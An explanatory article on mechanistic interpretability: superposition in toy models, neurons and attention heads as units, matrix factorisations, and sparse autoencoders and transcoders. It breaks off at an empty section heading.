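# Decomposing neural network weights into directions to address superposition

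## Superposition and the problem of finding a network's parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail to predict or change what the network does. The network's weights are millions or billions of numbers set by training, not written by a person. To study them, researchers have to break the network into smaller pieces. Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, is one family of methods that do this. It splits the weights into a sum of simple pieces, in the hope that each piece does one job and that the network uses only a few of them on any single input.

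A neural network is built from neurons, attention heads and layers, but these parts often don't match individual, intelligible jobs. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

### What a transformer consists of

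A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Theoretical work usually uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer has many neurons operating in parallel, so its weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

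Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each token, this model carries a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by adding its result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

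Each layer consists of attention followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. In this model, each attention layer has six heads, each working with 128 numbers per token. Standard code concatenates the heads' outputs before one final multiplication, which is equivalent to running each head separately and adding its result to the stream. The MLP works on each token separately. One matrix turns the stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 neuron inputs, a smooth function similar to ReLU acts on each input, and a second matrix turns the results back into 768 numbers.

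A head does two separable things. Its query-key (QK) part sets which earlier tokens the head draws from. Write xᵢ for the stream at the current token and xⱼ for the stream at an earlier one. Leaving aside the treatment of position, the attention score is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

and a function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output-value (OV) part sets what the head copies from those tokens:

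output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

If one holds the weights A fixed, the output is a purely linear function of the stream.

Elhage and colleagues found that the split between a head's QK and OV parts causes errors in one-layer models with attention and no MLPs. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the OV part's output depends only on the source token, "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" together. The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This error would be hard to guess from the model's behaviour alone, but it follows directly from the matrices.

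### Directions, and matrices that read one and write another

The outputs of a layer form a vector in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron or channel. A direction in that space is a unit vector v, and the dot product v · x measures how much of the activation x lies along v. A single neuron is the special case in which v points along an axis.

Much evidence suggests that networks represent features as directions. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction. The axes of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it to match would give the same model. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

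The simplest possible weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors:

M = u vᵀ, so that M x = u (v · x)

The rank-one matrix uvᵀ measures how much of the input x lies along v and multiplies u by that amount, so every output lies on the line through u. For example, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (2, 0, −1). The input (5, 0) has a dot product of 3 with v, so the output is (6, 0, −3). The input (−4, 3) is at right angles to v, so the output is zero.

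Such a matrix also takes few numbers to describe. The first MLP matrix in the four-layer model above has 3,072 × 768 entries, about 2.4 million, while a rank-one matrix of the same shape takes only 3,840 numbers. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. One way is to split an MLP neuron by neuron, since each row of the first matrix reads some direction of the stream and writes to a single neuron. It is hard to know which sum, if any, reflects how the network works.

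### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to draw. It receives n features, squeezes them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the originals:

h = W x, and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Each feature is zero with some fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the squeezed space. Multiplying out shows what goes into each reconstruction:

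x̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference, the unwanted effect of other features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, there would be no interference, but a space of m dimensions can hold only m such directions.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, training spreads the columns of W into a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Take columns of length one. Neighbours then overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. Switch on feature 1 alone, at full strength, with a bias of −0.31 everywhere:

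| Stage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀW x | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the bias | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only feature 1 has a nonzero output, at 0.69. ReLU removes the negative interference on its own. The bias lowers the positive interference to zero, but it also makes feature 1's output too small. Trained models compensate by lengthening the columns. A length of about 1.2 with a bias of about −0.45 restores the output to 1. Under either setting, any input below 0.31 still produces an output of zero.

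When two features are active, the accuracy of the output depends on which two they are. With unit columns, switching on neighbours 1 and 2 gives a perfect answer, because each one's leak into the other cancels the bias. Switching on features 1 and 3 gives a wrong answer. Their directions add up to a short vector pointing along feature 2, so the output shows the inactive feature 2 at 0.31 and every other feature at zero. If all five features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder could tell that input from an empty one.

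### Why sparse inputs make this pay

The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. When each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one and only 2% have two or more. If each were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more, so most inputs would produce the collisions described above.

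*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), considers an even smaller case, in which a single dimension must hold two on-off features, each active with probability p. The network can store the first feature and always output zero for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. It can also point the features in opposite directions and use ReLU to separate them by sign. This fails only when both features are on, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05.

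That result depends on the nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the shared dimension recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Accordingly, the toy model without its ReLU keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

With ReLU in place, sparsity changes the solution that training finds. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with five features of unequal importance. With dense inputs, it represented two features at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. The overlaps in the pentagon are not small, but their squares have the smallest possible sum. For any five unit directions in a plane, the squared overlaps, counted over ordered pairs, must add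 up to at least 7.5, and the pentagon meets that bound exactly. Sparsity makes these overlaps matter less often but doesn't remove them.

Superposition is easier in large networks because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, if small overlaps are tolerated. Real networks also seem to have a use for these extra directions. In the four-layer model above, 12,288 MLP neurons communicate through 768 channels, so many neurons must share channels. The number of neurons doesn't tell us the number of features, however, since many neurons might carry overlapping information.

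Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues were more guarded, and thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy models. The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model and can look up their directions in W. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so any claim of superposition there rests on a prior guess about what they are.

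Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are weak evidence of superposition by themselves, though researchers often point to them as a sign of it. A network with more features than neurons will have polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without superposition. If two features each lie along one neuron's axis, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues also describe models in which random initialisation puts several features on one neuron even though there are neurons to spare. Some of what looks like superposition could therefore be an awkward choice of axes.

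### Storing features and computing with them

The discussion so far covers storage, where a network puts values into a crowded space and reads them back out. A network also has to compute new values from the ones it stores. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over shared neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network trained with three features and six neurons learns this solution, using two neurons per feature. They also trained a network with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 features this way. Each neuron serves a single feature when inputs are dense, but when inputs are sparse enough, neurons become polysemantic and the network computes approximate absolute values for more features than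 it has neurons.

The weights show one way the network limits interference between features. A neuron may take in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, then pass its result on with the reciprocal weights ½ and 2. Each feature's own signal comes through at the right size, but the first feature leaks into the second's output at four times its proper size, while the second barely affects the first's. Another neuron then inhibits the output that receives the strong leak. This makes the positive error negative, so the final ReLU removes it.

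Storing features in superposition and computing in superposition need separate evidence. A layer might hold thousands of features in overlapping directions while each of its neurons performs a single function, or it might share its neurons among many functions. In theory, the two also require very different amounts of resources, and researchers dispute whether later test models really compute in superposition. The distinction is central to decomposing weights because the weights do the computing. A good list of the directions in a layer's activations describes what the layer represents, but not how the next layer uses it.

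### What would count as a part

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, describes reverse engineering as decomposing the network into components, describing what they do, and testing the descriptions. The later steps depend on the first, because if the components are badly chosen, even careful descriptions will describe the wrong things.

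Accuracy alone does not determine how to divide a network into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and full of polysemantic pieces. Treating the whole network as a single part would be just as accurate but would explain nothing.

The pentagon suggests a possible better answer. Its matrix W is the sum of five rank-one matrices, each of which maps one input feature to its direction in the plane. Braun and colleagues treat these five matrices as the model's true mechanisms. Because W has rank two, a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition can return at most two pieces. When only feature 1 is on, the other four matrices contribute nothing to W x, so one can study the first by itself. The five directions overlap in the plane, so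 features still interfere when several are on at once.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it might support claims that sampling the model's behaviour could not, for instance that no feature related to deception takes part in a given circuit. Such a claim depends on the list being complete and correct. In a toy model, one can read the parts off the columns of a matrix. A trained language model has no such labels, and how to split it into parts that a person can understand individually is an open problem.

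## Neurons, attention heads and matrix factorisation as units, 2020 to 2023

Researchers first tried the units that a network's code defines, such as neurons and attention heads. Each neuron has its own row of weights and each head has its own small matrices, so researchers can study either without inventing a new method. Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability used these units, and that work produced most of the evidence against using them.

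### Neurons in an image classifier

The most detailed case for neurons as units came from work on InceptionV1, an image classification network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called all three claims speculative. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, but in practice the direction was often a single neuron.

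Their best-supported example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Optimising an image to excite one of these neurons produces a picture of curves. Rotating a photograph that excites the neuron makes its response fade, and the next neuron in the family starts to respond.

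The weights fit this account. The connection from an earlier curve detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights lie along a curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights are negative when the orientations are opposite. Olah and colleagues also wrote a set of weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the trained ones. They could not explain many of the smaller weights.

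Other neurons are harder to describe. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so no shared visual property seems to explain the mixture. Neurons like this make the weights hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

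Olah and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons were a way for a network to represent its features with fewer neurons. Their evidence was a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars by combining windows at the top of an image patch with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect parts of dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the later mixing did not look accidental. A later layer can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

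They called this superposition, which was a reasonable guess. The experiment showed only that one feature shares neurons with others. Nobody had counted the features in the layer, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

### Labelling every neuron in a language model

Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, which is too slow for a large language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work with GPT-4. For each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on pieces of text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

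Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and said that most of these weren't very interesting. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower threshold and reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, about 1.7% of the total.

The other 98% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Some neurons may also represent a single thing for which people have no short description. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would see it respond to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and would not know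 what connects them.

The high scores were unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active for only 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted. For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

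The scoring method explains much of the gap. GPT-4's score came from ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the label is half wrong. It can still get a perfect score, because "2001" will almost never appear in five random excerpts.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their labels describe. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had on a prompt about a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. This is evidence against single neurons as units, but it doesn't show what the right units are. If the year is spread over many neurons, changing one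 of them would have very little effect on the answer.

Some neurons in language models have a clear role. Shi and colleagues describe tests on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, that found individual neurons detecting French text. Removing such a neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Finding a neuron that detects a feature is therefore much easier than showing that the model depends on that neuron.

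### Attention heads with several jobs

Attention heads seemed easier to interpret because researchers can see which tokens a head attends to. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it. An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer to continue text that has appeared before.

Suppose a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. At the position of "Lovelace", the previous-token head has already written into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Ada". The induction head's QK part matches this with the current token, so the head attends to "Lovelace". Its OV part then raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions that induction heads cause a visible bump in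 the loss when they form during training.

Labels for attention heads describe what a head does on the particular text researchers studied. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces how a small model predicts argument names in a Python function's description. One of the heads does different things in different parts of the same prompt.

Researchers then examined that head, the fourth in layer 1, on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. It most often attended to the few tokens before the current one, but it also acted as an induction head. In code, it attended from one line's indentation to a deeper indentation elsewhere. To test whether these behaviours mattered, they wrote prompts that called for each one, forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text, and measured how often the model's top prediction was still correct.

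| Behaviour | Number of prompts | Correct, head intact | Correct, attention overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% |

The model relied on the head for all of these tasks, though much less for the last. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers could not classify about 87% of the head's attention patterns at two common indentation tokens, so a more general rule might explain some of the behaviours. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless take the head as evidence that heads are no better than neurons as units. A later inspection of GPT-2 small also supports this view. At least 90% of its heads seemed to have several unrelated roles, based on the ten most prominent features of each head.

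### One job shared between heads

Conversely, a single function may be spread across several heads. In the May 2023 notes, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens with certain patterns inserted more often than chance. The patterns resembled "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head cannot learn both without also promoting "keep … in bay". When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

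Two months later they had worked out the algorithm for a model with two heads, and the analogy looked weaker. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that two heads are enough to learn a large number of these patterns perfectly. In terms of the example above, the method is as follows:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token and promotes its partner. At "in" it promotes "mind", and at "at" it promotes "bay", whether or not "keep" came earlier.
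2. Head 1 attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

The model therefore predicts "mind" only after "keep". The team was no longer certain that superposition was the right description, since two heads can handle many patterns without interference. But the example still shows a problem with studying heads individually. Head 0 seems to ignore "keep", and head 1 contributes nothing when the pattern occurs. Only the sum of their outputs implements the rule. Trained models were even messier, because they divided the patterns between the two heads.

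It is hard to establish how common this is in language models. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head that makes no sense by itself might perform several functions, or might perform part of a function that it shares with other heads. These cases are difficult to tell apart without knowing the model's true computations.

### Neurons and heads as ways of splitting the weights

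To study a network neuron by neuron is already to decompose its weights. Let rₖ be row k of an MLP's first matrix, cₖ column k of its second matrix, and eₖ the vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. Then

W_in = Σₖ eₖ rₖᵀ, and W_out = Σₖ cₖ eₖᵀ

Every term is a rank-one matrix. In the four-layer model from the previous section, each sum has 3,072 terms, one per neuron. Leaving out the final bias, the layer's output is also an exact sum over neurons:

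MLP(x) = Σₖ cₖ f(rₖ · x + bₖ)

where f is the nonlinearity and bₖ is the neuron's bias.

Splitting weights by attention head is coarser than splitting them by neuron. The model's value matrix W_V has 768 rows, and each of its six heads uses a block of 128. Filling the other rows with zeros turns each block into a matrix of rank at most 128, and the six matrices add up to W_V. The same holds for the query and key matrices, and for the output matrix when it is split by columns. As with neurons, the heads' outputs add up to the layer's output.

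Both splits lose nothing, but an exact split can still cut across the computation. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and the second receives x₁ − x₂. One can split the matrix by neuron or by feature:

| | Matrix | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron | [1, 1; 1, −1] | [1, 1; 0, 0] | [0, 0; 1, −1] |
| By feature | [1, 1; 1, −1] | [1, 0; 1, 0] | [0, 1; 0, −1] |

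(A semicolon starts a new row.) If only x₁ is active, both neuron pieces have an effect but the second feature piece contributes nothing, so the feature split gives a shorter account of what happens on that input.

Splitting by neuron has an advantage, however. Each neuron applies its nonlinearity to its own input, so the neurons' outputs add up. The two feature pieces, by contrast, are combined inside the nonlinearity. When both features are active, the second neuron computes f(x₁ − x₂), which in general can't be separated into a part due to x₁ and a part due to x₂. Any method that does not use neurons as units has to deal with this problem.

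Heads have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Each head has its own attention pattern, which is a real boundary in the computation. But if two heads attend to the same tokens with the same weights A, their combined output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O¹ W_V¹ + W_O² W_V²) xⱼ

The output is then the same however that sum is divided between the two heads, and a mechanism could lie partly in each. Later weight decompositions do find subcomponents that span heads. Merging the heads would not solve every problem of this kind. Braun and colleagues suggest that even a simple fact, such as the colour of the sky, might involve neurons spread across several layers.

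### Singular value decomposition

If the architecture doesn't supply the right pieces, perhaps the numbers in the weight matrix do. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

M = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term takes the input's component along the direction vₖ, multiplies it by a positive number σₖ called the singular value, and writes the result along the output direction uₖ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Keeping only the terms with the r largest singular values gives the closest rank-r approximation to M.

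*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that SVD almost completely describes how deep networks without nonlinearities learn hierarchies of concepts. In 2022, researchers found that applying SVD to a transformer's weights also tends to produce interpretable directions.

They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, and decomposed the OV matrix of each head and the MLP matrices. To interpret a direction in the residual stream, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns the stream into a score for every token, and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In one late head, the top tokens for different directions were about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Another head had no overall subject, but many of its directions had one, such as frost, rain or dogs.

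In the later layers, the researchers judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions to be clearly interpretable, while most individual neurons looked polysemantic when examined the same way. Deleting one direction from the weights mostly changed the scores of tokens related to its theme, but it was often hard to change the model's final output this way because other layers had similar effects. The method never worked for the QK part of attention.

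The network may not use a direction separately even if it yields a coherent list of words, because words on the same subject occur together in text and almost any compression of language data will group them. Decades-old techniques for document search, which apply SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, also yield directions with clear themes. Looking only at the directions with the largest singular values can also mislead, since *Small Singular Values Matter* finds signs of learned structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. SVD still has the advantage of requiring no training, which is why *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* revives it for MLP weights.

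The pentagon from the previous section shows a deeper limit. With columns of length one, its matrix is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second row of W | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The squares in each row add up to 2.5 and the two rows are perpendicular, so both singular values are √2.5 (about 1.58). One valid SVD has the two rows as its pieces. The first piece reads all five features and writes to the horizontal axis, and the second reads features 2 to 5 and writes to the vertical axis. But because the singular values are equal, rotating both output directions by any angle and adjusting the input directions to match gives another valid SVD. The choice between these SVDs is arbitrary, and none isolates a feature.

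Real matrices rarely have exactly equal singular values, but unequal values don't help much. If feature 1's column has length 1.2, the singular values become 1.71 and 1.58, and the first output direction coincides with feature 1's direction. The first piece still responds to all five features, however, because every other column overlaps with that direction. The matrix also still has rank two, so there are only two pieces for five features. Shi and colleagues point out that principal component analysis and other conventional factorisations have a similar limit.

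### Non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, usually approximately, but their directions need not be perpendicular. Instead, every number in every piece must be zero or positive. The pieces therefore cannot cancel each other, so each tends to pick out a group of entries that are large together. Neuron activations after a ReLU are never negative, and *Weight-based Decomposition* cites work from 2018 that successfully used the method to cluster them.

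Weights can be negative, so factorising them requires a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation. One option lets the output directions have any sign and requires only that each component's input weights be non-negative. In 2021, researchers studying InceptionV1 used this kind of factorisation to condense the connections between layers into a few groups that they could draw.

Unlike SVD, this variant can return more pieces than the rank of the matrix. For the pentagon, every column of W must be a sum of the chosen output directions with non-negative coefficients. Two directions are too few, because their non-negative combinations span less than 180 degrees and the pentagon's columns point all the way round. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough. If they lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, feature 1 is the first direction by itself, and feature 2 is 0.86 of the first plus 1.10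 of the second. The fit is perfect, but it has three pieces instead of five, and rotating the three directions gives an equally perfect fit.

W can be split into five pieces in infinitely many ways. In the correct split, each piece is one column of W, but nothing in the entries of W favours this split over the others. The columns are the best pieces because the features usually occur one at a time, so most inputs need only one piece. To use that fact, a method needs the network's inputs or activations as well as its weights.

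## Directions in activation space, from sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

The most popular way to use a network's activations has been to look for directions in them without analyzing the weights. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, and only a few are active at once, each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Since 2023, researchers have learned dictionaries for larger and larger language models, at first to describe single layers and later to trace computations across layers.

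### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. It handles each activation vector h as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix U and adds a bias b, which gives one number for each direction in the dictionary.
2. A nonlinear function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, leaving z = σ(Uh + b). The entries of z are the latents, and L0 is the number of them that are nonzero.
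3. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction dᵢ and adds up the results: ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + c.

Training adjusts U, b, c and the directions to lower the loss

|h − ĥ|² + λ S(z)

where S is a penalty on active latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so researchers label the latents afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one.

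The original penalty was the sum of the latents' values. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking every value, even when the right latents are on. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs. A JumpReLU SAE leaves outputs above a learned threshold unchanged, sets the rest to zero, and penalises L0 directly.

An SAE can have more latents than the layer has dimensions, so it can represent the pentagon, which singular value decomposition could not. For example, an SAE could have five latents that read and write the pentagon's five unit directions, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.35. When only feature 1 is on, the encoder produces 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first number exceeds the threshold, and the reconstruction is exact. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their sum lies along feature 2's direction, as before.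 The encoder produces 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so only latent 2 is active. The reconstruction is again exact, but the active latent represents feature 2, which is off.

Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the true directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. SAEs of two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them on the same data, so the result depends heavily on the SAE's design.

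By 2024, researchers had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents were ever active. Some of the Claude latents responded to code vulnerabilities, sycophancy or deception, and forcing selected latents to high values changed the model's output as their labels suggested. These successes were hand-picked, and in a later comparison on 500 concepts chosen in advance, simple supervised detectors beat SAE latents. The main advantage of an SAE is that researchers can use it to find candidate concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

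### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the next MLP transforms them. A latent before the MLP connects to one after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Suppose latent i in one layer writes the direction dᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later layer reads the direction uⱼ. The direct contribution of latent i to latent j's input is

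zᵢ (dᵢ · uⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but dᵢ · uⱼ depends only on the transcoders' weights. Researchers call this second factor the virtual weight between the two latents.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often turns up in one layer after another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each latent reads from one layer and helps to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

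ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D(k→ℓ) z(k)

where z(k) holds the latents that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ.

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token. They put it in place of all the model's MLPs and tested it on prompts that the original model had answered correctly but without high confidence. The substitute gave the same top prediction on half of them. Because errors build up from layer to layer, the team usually studied one prompt at a time, with corrections:

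1. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps at the values they took.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error term at every layer and token equal to whatever the transcoder missed. The output now matches the original exactly, by construction.
3. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to the input of each later one, including through the fixed attention heads. Every step between latents is now linear, so the contributions add up.
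4. Keep only the latents and connections with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the latents and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

The result is an attribution graph. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". Researchers treat such a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing latents in the original model.

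Cross-layer transcoders gave shorter and more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders. On average, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output did not pass through error terms, compared with 37% for per-layer ones with the same total number of latents.

These methods are now in wide use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to a model that handles both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to an image generator. In all six settings *DifFRACT* tested, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs at the same L0, or slightly more accurate. Earlier comparisons on language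 models gave conflicting results about which was better.

### Reconstruction error

The parts of an activation that a dictionary misses can greatly affect the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

A larger dictionary helps, but perhaps not enough. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs of different sizes on open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For one layer of the largest model, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

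0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This formula gives 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation, so better training could prove it wrong. The errors also have structure. Large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones, and a linear function of the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. This gives some hope of reducing the errors, and Engels and colleagues reduced them by using SAE outputs from earlier layers.

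Attribution graphs show the missing part as error terms. Ameisen and colleagues found plausible mechanisms on many prompts despite these terms, but on others the terms hid everything of interest. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph didn't show why the model refused. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

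### Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary

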